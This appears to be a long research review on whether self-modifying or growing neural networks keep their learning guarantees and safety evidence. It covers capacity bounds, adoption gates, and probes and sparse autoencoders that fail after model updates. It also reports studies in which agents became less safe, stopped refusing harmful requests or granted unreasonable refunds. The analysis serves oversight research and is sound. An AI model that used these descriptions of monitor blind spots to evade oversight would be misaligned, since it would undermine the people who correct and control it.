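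Comparisons that use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter for language models, are just as mixed. After Guo and colleagues trained an adapter on the same 100 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to only 2% of harmful requests, but with 5,000 examples it did so for 45%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found the opposite pattern when they trained a larger model to write insecure code. With an adapter, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. But when they trained all the weights on bad medical advice instead, about 19% were misaligned.

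LoRA also shows that adding a component doesn't always add capacity. If a layer's weights form a table of numbers W, the adapter learns two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The layer then uses W + BA. After training, engineers can add BA to W permanently and discard the adapter without changing what the network computes. The adapter therefore can't produce a network that training W directly couldn't. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that monitors of a model's internal activity deteriorated substantially in 43% of tests, whether the adapter stayed separate or became part of the old weights.

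The sceptic is right about adapters like these. If the hospital's software normally keeps its weights fixed in service, a LoRA adapter lets it learn things it otherwise couldn't, but so would letting it retrain the weights. The important decision is whether to let the software keep learning at all.

### What new structure can add

The sceptic can't explain away the two-unit network, because no weight change would have let the smaller network give both right answers. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can have large effects by redirecting abilities a network already has. In the models Guo and colleagues fine-tuned, the internal signal for refusing was still present, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it near the output. Training on just ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero.

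In practice, this difference matters more for a small network close to the limit of what it can learn than for a large language model. A large model can already learn a wider range of behaviour than anyone could test, and a few extra units would hardly change that.

Adding an input to a network of any size can also leave its outputs the same at first. Suppose the hospital's software began to read patients' earlier scans as well as the current one. The new input's weights would start at zero, so the software's outputs wouldn't change. After training, the software might rely on earlier scans in ways that the original tests couldn't have revealed, since those tests contained no earlier scans. Changing the weights without adding the input couldn't create this problem.

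New structure can also carry signals that existing monitors don't receive. *Side-Tuning* (Zhang, Sax and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to adapt a network by leaving it unchanged and blending its output with that of a second, smaller network. Suppose the original network scores a mammogram 0.2, the side network scores it 0.8, and the system averages them to get 0.5. A monitor connected only to the original network would receive the same signals as before, whatever the side network had learned. Retraining the original network would tend to change the monitor's readings, though it might also make them misleading.

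A change of architecture could also remove the reasoning that monitors read. Many current language models write out their reasoning as text, which overseers can check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a move to models that reason through internal numbers would end this kind of monitoring. The loss might not always be serious. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint, and found that whether hidden reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor.

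Under a rule that required retesting only after growth, overseers would have missed the loss of safety behaviour that Guo and colleagues found, so the sceptic is right that substantial weight changes need testing too. But the sceptic is wrong about what to test, because structural changes may need new tests and monitors. After a weight change, an overseer can repeat the old tests and compare the results. After a change that adds an input or a separate pathway, the old tests may not exercise the new part and the old monitors may not be connected to it.

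When only the weights change, the network's fixed structure limits what it can learn, but a system that can keep adding units has no such limit unless someone sets one. Wang and colleagues prove that certain general guarantees about learning from examples still hold under self-modification only if the set of models the system can reach has bounded capacity.

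## Whether growth can outrun the evidence used to approve it

A system that keeps growing must decide which additions to keep, usually by testing the enlarged system on labelled examples. As its capacity rises, more of the functions it could learn will do well on any given set of examples by luck, so a good score is weaker evidence for keeping an addition. Wang, Dorchen and Jin worked out when a good score stops guaranteeing anything. They first released the theory as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025). Wang and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The revision changed the central theorem in a way that matters for oversight.

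### Measuring capacity

The theory treats a system's structure as a hypothesis class, the set of all functions the system could compute with any choice of weights. It measures the capacity of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

The earlier learner labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. With a linear polynomial, it can label two points in all four possible ways but can't label three points positive, negative, positive, so its VC dimension is 2. Quadratics can label three points in every way but can't produce alternating labels on four, so their VC dimension is 3. In general, polynomials of degree d have VC dimension d + 1.

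A polynomial of degree 149 can fit any labels on 150 different points, even labels chosen by tossing a coin. A perfect score on those points would therefore be no evidence that the polynomial will label the next point correctly.

### The theorem

The guarantee at stake is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of functions is PAC-learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to come close, with high probability, to the lowest error any function in the class achieves. The number can depend on how close and how probable the result must be, but it has to work for every possible source of data. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that, in this standard setting, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

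Wang and colleagues asked what happens when the class itself keeps changing. They define the reachable set as all the functions in every class the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. In the revised version, the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the reachable set has a finite VC dimension.

One half of the proof assumes that the VC dimension is some finite number K. With m training examples, the measured error of every function in the reachable set is then close to its true error, all at the same time. The largest gap is about

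c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. Because the bound covers every reachable function at once, it doesn't matter which ones the system passes through or how many changes it makes. If it ends by picking the function with the fewest training errors in its final class, that function will be close to the best in that class.

The other half assumes that the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the system has 100 training examples. Because the VC dimension is infinite, reachable functions can label some set of 200 points in every possible way. Suppose the examples come from these points, and a coin toss sets each point's label. The system sees at most 100 of the points and can't infer the remaining labels from them, so it gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error is at least 25%, even though some reachable function labels all 200 points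 correctly. The same argument works for any number of examples, using twice as many points, so no number is enough for every case.

The theory treats a change of architecture as a change in the class of functions the system can choose from. Describing growth this way doesn't affect which changes the system accepts or which function it picks, so the theorem applies directly to new units, adapters and connections. Weight changes stay within a class, so a better training method can't restore the guarantee once the class has infinite capacity.

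Wang and colleagues offer a separate limit for weight changes, based on the total size of the training steps. An operator can keep the expected gap between training error and true error small by stopping once that total reaches a preset maximum. The revised proof requires a training schedule that wouldn't change if someone replaced a single example, which rules out many systems that use their own results to determine how long they train.

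Frozen weights don't prove that the range of programs a coding agent can produce is fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers agents that leave their language model unchanged but rewrite the prompts, tools and checking code around it. Under the paper's assumptions, this rewriting can widen that range, and an agent can keep improving only if the range keeps expanding.

### Why a limit on each step isn't enough

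The 2025 theorem limited the VC dimension of each reachable class separately, but its proof also assumed that all these classes fit inside one larger family of limited capacity. The revised theorem includes the pooled set of classes, and a simple example shows why this is necessary.

In software with no adjustable weights, each version computes exactly one function. A class with one function has a VC dimension of 0, because it can't label even a single point both ways, so an overseer who measured the capacity of each version would record 0 every time. But if the system may replace its function with any other, the set of functions it can reach contains every function and has an infinite VC dimension. The system can then learn through its replacements. For example, a hospital that switched every night to a different fixed mammogram reader, chosen for the best score on the same old images, would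 in effect be training on those images.

A growth budget can solve this part of the problem. If a network builds itself from a fixed list of parts and can use only a limited number of them, it has a finite number of possible structures. Pooling a finite number of classes, each with a finite VC dimension, produces a class that also has a finite VC dimension. For ordinary networks, a lifetime limit of five adapters would therefore meet the theorem's condition, but a limit of one new adapter a month would not, because the total could rise forever.

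### The Two-Gate rule

A finite capacity can still be far too large for the available evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Two-Gate rule, which sets two conditions for adopting a change. Before looking at held-out data, the operator chooses a family of functions with a VC dimension of at most K. The system may adopt a change only if the new class of functions lies inside that family and the new version's held-out error is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old version's. The term ε is the most that held-out error is likely to differ from true error for any function in the family, and τ is the smallest real improvement the operator wants.

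The rule uses 2ε because each of the two measurements can be off by up to ε. Suppose ε is 3.6 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the old version was wrong on 20% of the held-out examples. Then the new version must be wrong on no more than 11.8% of them. In the worst case, its true error is 15.4% and the old version's is 16.4%, an improvement of 1 point.

The size of ε follows the same formula as before, with the number of held-out examples in place of m. With 10,000 held-out examples, 95% confidence, and the constant c (which Wang and colleagues don't specify) taken as 1, the requirements are:

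| Capacity cap, K | ε | Required improvement before adding τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 10.1 points | 20.3 points |
| 1,000 | 31.7 points | 63.3 points |

Guessing between two labels is wrong half the time, so a classifier that starts out at least as good as guessing could not improve by 63 points. At that capacity, the gate would reject every change. Lowering the required improvement back to 7.2 points would take about 770,000 held-out examples.

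A capacity of 1,000 is also small. For networks of ReLU units, Wang and colleagues suggest estimating capacity as a constant times W ln W, where W is the number of parameters. With that constant also set to 1, a network with about 190 parameters has a capacity of 1,000. Xie's growing networks started with 12,020 parameters, which gives a capacity of about 113,000. At that capacity, getting the requirement down to 7.2 points would take some 87 million held-out examples.

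The results depend heavily on c. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.10 in their demonstration, with 60 held-out examples and a cap of 31. Under the formula, the gate then required an improvement of about 15 points plus τ. With c at 1, it would have required about 150 points plus τ, and no change could have passed.

The rule also limits how many changes a system can adopt. Each one lowers the true error by at least τ, so the number can't exceed

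(starting error − lowest error possible within the family) / τ

If the true error starts at 20%, the lowest possible error is 8%, and τ is 1 point, the system can adopt at most 12 changes, however many it proposes. If τ is 0, the limit disappears.

Wang and colleagues suggest letting the cap rise with the square root of the amount of training data so that improvement can continue. For example, 100 times as much data would allow 10 times the capacity. The held-out set would have to grow too, or ε would rise with the cap. The revised version adds that a rising cap gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data rather than a single guarantee for the whole process.

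In the demonstration, a learner with 150 training examples raised the degree of its polynomial step by step, up to 30. A policy that kept accepting more capacity ended with a test error of 0.409, against 0.350 under the Two-Gate rule. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so no method could have done much better than 0.35. The experiment shows less about the cap, which was set at 31, the capacity of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. If the learner's inputs were single numbers, the cap never rejected anything, and every rejection came from the held-out test.

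### Objections to capacity bounds

The theory assumes that training and test examples all come independently from one fixed source. The systems most likely to grow on their own tend to break this assumption, because a change in the data is often what makes them grow. The hospital could use held-out images from the old scanner to check that the software still reads those correctly, but no formula can turn them into evidence about the new scanner. To use the gate as intended, the hospital would need labelled images from the new scanner, and reliable labels could take years to obtain because cancers can take that long to show up.

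PAC learning also requires one number of examples to be enough for every function in the class. Learning theory has a weaker guarantee, in which harder functions may take more examples. The set of all polynomials, with no limit on degree, meets only the weaker guarantee. A system with unlimited growth could therefore still learn, but nobody could say beforehand how much data it would need.

Large neural networks routinely do much better than worst-case bounds suggest. When the formula gives an ε of more than 100 points, it provides no information about whether the model will fail. Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized model may work well on new data, because ordinary training tends to favour simple functions. But they argue that a self-modifying system can expand hundreds of times, and that this tendency can't offset the risk that builds up with each expansion.

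The evidence for that reply is mixed. Their own support for it is the polynomial demonstration, which used a small model and very noisy data. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which cites the theorem as a limit on self-improving agents, also cites research in which agents that automatically rewrote the software around them overfitted severely. But Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite several studies in which researchers reused the same benchmark many times with less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. They test whether compression explains this in AI research agents. If a short description can reproduce what an agent did, the agent can't have learned much about the particular test examples.

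Another objection is to how Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification can destroy a system's ability to learn. In the 2025 version, the agent's utility (the score it tries to raise) includes a bonus for capacity itself. An agent with that bonus will keep growing even when growth brings no other benefit, and it's hard to see why anyone would build one. Wang and colleagues reply that the main theorem and the Two-Gate rule don't depend on the bonus, because any policy that permits unlimited growth can cross the boundary.

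This is right, but the bonus does affect how far growth goes. An agent whose only goal was to fit a fixed set of examples would have no reason to grow after fitting them perfectly. If it fitted polynomials to 150 examples, it would never need a degree above 149. But it could have memorised its data by then, so even limited growth can do harm. If new examples kept arriving, the agent would have new reasons to grow.

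The most practical objection is that nobody can measure the capacity of most real systems. A parameter count isn't enough in general, because even a function with a single weight, the sign of sin(wx), has an infinite VC dimension. A large enough w makes it oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen points. For systems that aren't plain networks, Wang and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as the size of a searchable document collection or of an agent's library of functions. But the guarantee holds only if the stand-in limits the capacity of the whole reachable set, and they don't show that these do. They say the main open problem is finding measures for systems that combine several kinds of change, since two small changes can together add much more capacity than either alone.

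A cap also has drawbacks. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that an explicit capacity limit used in continual learning research is hard to measure and enforce outside simple cases, and that limiting capacity gives up the gains from scale that have driven much of the progress in machine learning.

### Gates that don't measure capacity

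Capacity matters much less when the test data is fresh. Suppose evaluators collect 10,000 new labelled examples only after the system has frozen a new version. With 95% confidence, the error measured on them will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, whether the network has ten weights or ten billion. Reusing the same examples can save a lot of labelling, but each result influences what the system tries next, so later versions become partly fitted to the test.

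In *PACE* (2026), Shawn describes the usual rule of keeping any change that scores higher as a long series of uncorrected significance tests. Even if no proposed change were a real improvement, some would score higher by chance, and the system would keep modifying itself in response to noise. Fresh data in every round would solve this, but Shawn notes that self-improving agents rarely have a steady supply of it.

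In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a fixed limit on the chance of error over the system's whole life and divide it among the tests of proposed changes. If the overall chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement must stay below 5%, they can allow 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, a quick screening test without this protection accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of runs. The guarantee applies only while the measure of success stays the same and the system can't alter the tests that approve its changes.

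This gate has no capacity cap, but it still needs a lot of data. With a simple version of the test, about 51,000 fresh comparisons are enough to give a true improvement of 2 points an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt. By the tenth attempt, this rises to about 82,000. Other tests can need fewer.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found a way to reuse the same test set. Their gate, REUSE, returns only which change it accepted, if any, not the scores. The test data can then influence later proposals only through the record of past decisions, and the gate counts how many records are possible. Suppose the system proposes eight changes in each round and the gate has accepted two before round ten. There are 36 possible pairs of rounds for those two acceptances and eight possible changes in each round, so there are 36 × 8 × 8 = 2,304 possible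 records. The gate makes its test strict enough to allow for all of them.

In this example, if the old and new versions give different results on 10% of cases, the gate can reliably detect an improvement of about 2 points with 10,000 test examples. That 2-point threshold is much lower than the 7 to 63 points in the table, and it doesn't depend on the system's capacity.

Sun and colleagues tested the gate on a system that learned to identify a type of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, including changes to the kind of model. With 2,000 test examples, always taking the best-scoring change accepted 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all the changes accepted, while REUSE accepted no false improvements.

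On this task, though, the false improvements did not make the final system noticeably worse. The simple rule raised true accuracy by 7.04 points, and REUSE raised it by 7.02. After 200 rounds, the reused test overstated the simple rule's total gain by only 0.43 points. A stricter conventional correction also accepted no false improvements, but it gained only 2.35 points because it rejected too many real ones. Reusing the test still made individual approvals unreliable. Nearly one in five was wrong, which would matter to an overseer who has to vouch for each new version.

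A test is harder to reuse when it has several criteria. A hospital's test, for example, might track missed cancers, false alarms and results for each scanner. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies tests that report the best score so far under different weightings of the criteria. Over part of the range it examines, the number of test examples needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria. It also describes an attack that works even when the test reports only new best scores, which weakens a common explanation of why reuse has usually seemed harmless.

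### Failing to learn and being dangerous

The theorem concerns whether a system can learn reliably, not whether it is safe. Software that never flags a mammogram has a VC dimension of 0 because it computes a single function, but it misses every cancer. A system with unlimited capacity might still behave well. Without the guarantee, good scores on a limited set of examples no longer prove good performance elsewhere, which matters for safety when people rely on those scores. In their position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that losing the guarantee could also make a system harder to correct.

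Passing a gate doesn't establish safety either, because all the gates described so far test average performance. Software that missed all 73 screen-detected cancers among the London trial's 9,266 cases, but got everything else right, would have an error rate of 0.8%. A new adapter could therefore improve the average by reducing false alarms while missing more cancers. The hospital would need a separate test for missed cancers, and the 73 cancers would provide far less evidence than the full 9,266 cases. Sun and colleagues leave controlling safety measures alongside performance to future work.

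Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that judge safety directly. One such gate scores each proposed change and accepts those above a threshold. If some unsafe changes score as well as safe ones, the gate can accept fewer unsafe changes only by rejecting more safe ones. Scrivens calculates that if safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average, the gate can accept at most about 87 of them over a million proposals while keeping the expected number of unsafe acceptances to one or less. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept about 500,000.

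Scrivens demonstrates a proof-based gate on adapters for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to its weights were correct. It relies on a proof that a change stays close enough to a known safe setting of the weights. The method assumes a fixed set of weights, so it would need a new proof for a system that adds more.

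## Whether earlier safety tests and monitors still apply after a change

An adoption gate checks a change against a few measures, but the case for a system's safety usually rests on much more evidence. It can include tests before release, attempts to make the system misbehave, monitors of its internal activity, and a written argument that connects them. Repeating all of this after every addition would take a lot of work, so an overseer needs to know which earlier results still apply.

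### What a test result refers to

If the hospital tests its mammogram software in March and the software adds an adapter in June, the March result still holds for the March version. It is evidence about the June version only if we also assume something about how the two versions are related.

Sometimes that assumption is easy to state. If the software sends images from the old scanner through the old components only, and those components haven't changed, the March result applies to those images exactly as before. Now suppose the software sends a share q of the old scanner's images through the new adapter by mistake. In the worst case, it gets all of those wrong, so:

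error in June on old-scanner images ≤ error in March + q

If the March error was 5% and 3% of images are misrouted, the June error can't exceed 8%. Retraining every weight gives no such limit, because any output might change. Growth can therefore keep more of the old evidence valid than ordinary retraining does.

The limit is much less useful for cancers, which are so rare that the misrouted 3% could include all of them. Routing can also fail far more than 3% of the time, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

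An approval often names a product, which leaves it unclear whether the approval covers only the tested version or every version that the product's growth rule could produce. Test results don't have this ambiguity, and the March tests support approving only the tested version.

### Behavioural tests and red-teaming

A behavioural test scores a system's outputs on a set of inputs. Repeating the test after a change shows whether the system still handles those inputs well, but not whether they are still the right inputs to test.

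The two-unit network from earlier, f(x) = 2·relu(x) + v·relu(−x), is an extreme case because its second unit outputs 0 for every positive x. If the original test contained only positive numbers, the network would get the same score after growth whatever the value of v, even though its outputs for negative numbers could be very wrong. A hospital that tested its new adapter only on old-scanner images could miss errors in the same way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they say that safety research on language models mostly evaluates a "static snapshot".

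In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. If they don't succeed, that is evidence only about the attacks they tried and the defences they faced. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is unusually specific about both. It compares an automated red-teaming system with the company's bug bounties, which paid outsiders for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026.

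An overseer can save old attacks and replay them against a changed system, but none of them was designed for the new component. A red team that tested the system with growth turned off would also never have tried to get it to add an adapter and influence what the adapter learned.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect something, such as a harmful request. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each unit's output by a fixed weight, add the results, and raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers usually train a probe on one version of a model and then leave it unchanged.

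A probe trained on a network's internal activity still works after a structural change only if it receives activity from the same units and that activity still represents the same thing. If a layer grows from 1,000 units to 1,100, a probe with 1,000 weights ignores the other 100. If the network adds a layer before layer 12, the old layer 12 becomes layer 13, and a probe attached by layer number receives the wrong activity. A new component can also change the input to later units, so their outputs can change even if their own weights don't.

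Duan tested fixed probes on two language models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, after twelve kinds of update. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Duan measured their accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

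Storing the models' weights with fewer digits did little harm to the probes, whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and about one test in seven ended below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes for unsafe requests. An overseer who checked only the probes for unsafe requests would have greatly underestimated the damage to those for personal information.

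The information itself usually survived. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled data. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a conversion from the new activity back to the old. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a fairly lenient standard. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

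AUROC is limited as a safety check because it ignores the alarm threshold. Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and any score of 4 or more sets off the alarm. The probe makes no mistakes. If an update adds 2 to every score, the harmful requests still score highest, so AUROC is still perfect, but two harmless requests now set off the alarm. If the update subtracts 2 instead, the probe misses one of the harmful requests.

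Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a probe's false-alarm rate can change sharply after a model update even when its AUROC barely changes. They set thresholds so that probes for harmful requests would flag 1% of harmless ones, then applied the same probes and thresholds to later releases of the models. In 18 comparisons across 16 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

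The comparison in which false alarms fell is more worrying, because the change could be mistaken for an improvement. Between two successive versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by running stored harmless requests through the new model and choosing a new threshold, which required no new labels. They also tested a check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of those requests' scores. On a larger set of comparisons from the first phase of their study, the check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and it correctly passed 90% of the others. They had less success restoring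 the rate by converting the new activity back to the old form, as Duan did. With one of the two conversions they tried, the rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

Other evidence gives more support for reusing old probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes could keep working even when a model's internal activity had changed considerably. A measured change inside a model therefore doesn't prove that its monitors have failed.

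How well a probe works after a change may also depend on which part of the text it uses. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes trained on one version to identify a text's authorship worked almost as well on the other when they used the model's activity from the text itself. At the point where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version did less well after post-training in four of six model families. This may partly explain why Duan found larger drops in AUROC than Shire and Kim did. Duan's probes used only the last token, or word fragment, of each request, while theirs averaged over many tokens.

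None of these experiments enlarged a model and then checked whether its old probes still worked. Shire and Kim required both versions to have the same number of parameters and the same layer width, so they could not compare Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. Duan defined an update as a change that keeps the architecture the same, so that layer numbers would still match. Some of Duan's models ran with separate adapters, but these were LoRA adapters, which are equivalent to weight changes.

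The closest evidence on changes in size comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). Its probes use a list of similarities between a model's internal representations of a text and of a fixed set of reference texts, so the list has the same length however wide the model is. A probe moved from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached an AUROC of 94.8 out of 100, against 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model, but transfer into the smaller model was close to guessing. The first result suggests that a monitor can still work after a large increase in size if its designers plan for it, although the larger model in this test was trained separately, not grown from the smaller one.

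A good conversion between versions isn't enough evidence that a monitor works, so an overseer would still have to test the converted probe on examples of what it is supposed to catch. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that flexible conversions between models matched the reference texts more closely than simple rotations did, but transferred probes less well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers can often match these patterns to recognisable concepts. The dictionary comes from one version of the model, so using it on a later version assumes that the patterns are still much the same.

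*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested this by pruning a model, which means setting some of its weights to zero, and applying the original autoencoder to the pruned model. For Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, the autoencoder failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the model's activity before pruning. Pruning half the weights raised this to 2.4% with a method that takes account of how active each weight's input is, and to 7.7% with a method that removes the smallest weights. The second method also reduced the average number of active patterns from 11.4 to 4.5, so the autoencoder no longer registered many of the concepts an overseer might look for.

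Pruning is close to the reverse of growth. A pruned model may still use patterns in the autoencoder's old dictionary, while a new component could introduce patterns that the dictionary lacks. The autoencoder would then either leave out the new patterns or describe them with old ones that don't really fit.

A rise in the unexplained share could serve as a warning, but a small new component might barely raise it. For example, a new component might produce 1% of the variation in a layer's activity, all of which the autoencoder misses. If the autoencoder still misses 1.1% of the rest, the unexplained share becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.011, or about 2.1%. That is less than the 2.4% that followed careful pruning, which the paper describes as small enough to keep using the old autoencoder. The unexplained share alone therefore couldn't distinguish a harmless change from a component that the autoencoder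 misses completely.

### How far developers rely on internal monitors

Developers already monitor models' internal activity, alongside other safeguards. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and further automated investigation above them.

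Several layers of monitoring offer some protection against an outdated probe, because another layer might catch what the probe misses. They offer less if the other layers examine only the cases the probe flags. A drop in the probe's detection rate like the one in Mistral's update would then reduce what every later layer could find.

Developers may come to depend more on these tools. Lindsey worries that problems will become harder to catch from a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of its thinking takes place internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

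A full explanation of how a model works could in principle show what a new component does, but leading researchers have moved away from seeking one. Lindsey's team has turned to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. For now, an overseer would have to judge a new component mainly by testing it.

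### Safety cases for a system that changes

A safety case can fail after a change even when every test result in it is still true, because the change can invalidate a step in the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide an argument about monitoring into six claims. One is that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally, and another is that they would detect a model acting without authorisation. The same approach makes it easier to see what growth would affect. A new pathway that no monitor covers would undermine a claim about coverage, while a shift in a probe's scores would undermine a claim about detection. If a safety case argues that a system is *unable* to do something dangerous, an increase in capacity could undermine it even while every monitor still works.

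The simplest approach is to limit the safety case to one version and reopen it after any structural change. For software that grows often, the developer could instead argue that anything its growth rule produces will be safe enough. That argument would need a limit on what the system can add, evidence that the adoption gate catches bad additions, and a way to attach monitors to each new component.

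The developer could gather some of that evidence by growing many copies in a laboratory and testing each one. If one version in 20 were unsafe, the chance of finding none in 59 independent trials would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A developer who found no unsafe versions in 59 trials could be about 95% confident that the rule produces them less than 5% of the time. This holds only if the laboratory data resembles what the software will receive in use and the tests recognise an unsafe version. Patients and scanners differ between hospitals, so the first condition would be hard to meet. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high for most medical uses.

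### Safety before and after self-modification

Researchers have measured what happens to safety when AI agents change themselves, though mostly without adding anything to a neural network. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, separates agents that update their model's weights from those that change only their memory, tools or interface. Shao and colleagues tested both kinds:

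| Agent | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent, which operates a computer | The model's weights | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| SE-Agent, which writes code | Strategies stored in memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Coding agent improved by a program called AFlow | The steps for producing an answer | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

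SEAgent trains on tasks that it creates from its own recent failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but did neither afterwards. The training changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model without adding components, so the result is evidence about self-directed learning, not structural growth.

It isn't clear how much the self-direction mattered either. To find out, researchers would need to compare SEAgent with an agent trained for as long on tasks people chose. Guo and colleagues' experiment with 100 harmless examples showed that ordinary fine-tuning can do at least as much damage.

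The AFlow result is closer to structural growth. The agent began with a single step that generated an answer. AFlow searched for a better procedure and arrived at one that generated three separate answers, then chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the final step could select a more detailed answer over a safer one.

If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of harmful requests, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The new procedure's measured refusal rate was 5.6%, close to what we would expect if it refused only when every attempt did. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the example shows that adding copies of an already tested component can produce a system that behaves very differently.

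The speed of the decline in safety also varied. Shao and colleagues found that models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually. A customer service agent that learned from its memory stayed stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Monthly tests might catch a gradual decline but miss a sudden one for weeks.

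*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents became less safe when they stored and reused experience from harmless tasks, in every model and setting it tested. *SEABench* (2026) ran 720 safety tests on agents before and after self-modification. The share of tasks they completed rose from 35.7% to 47.2%, but safety failures also rose significantly. The benchmark deliberately targets situations in which user satisfaction and outside pressure lead to later failures, so its results don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

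However, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that one form of self-modification "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". They monitored agents running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous AI agents, as they interacted on Moltbook, an online community for such agents. The agents modified their own behaviour by absorbing content that the community had produced.

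The wording is cautious, and the change was in the content the agents had absorbed, so the result has little bearing on new network components. It is still useful evidence that self-modification doesn't always make agents less safe. Some of the same researchers had worked on *Your Agent May Misevolve*, so the contrast is unlikely to be due to rival teams having different outlooks. The 2026 report also found that agents continued to reuse tools unsafely, and that reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection.

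### Whether every update raises the same problem

A developer could reply that all of this applies to any software update, and most of the evidence supports that. The probes failed after ordinary releases and fine-tuning, and SEAgent's architecture never changed. Self-directed growth might therefore seem to need no special treatment.

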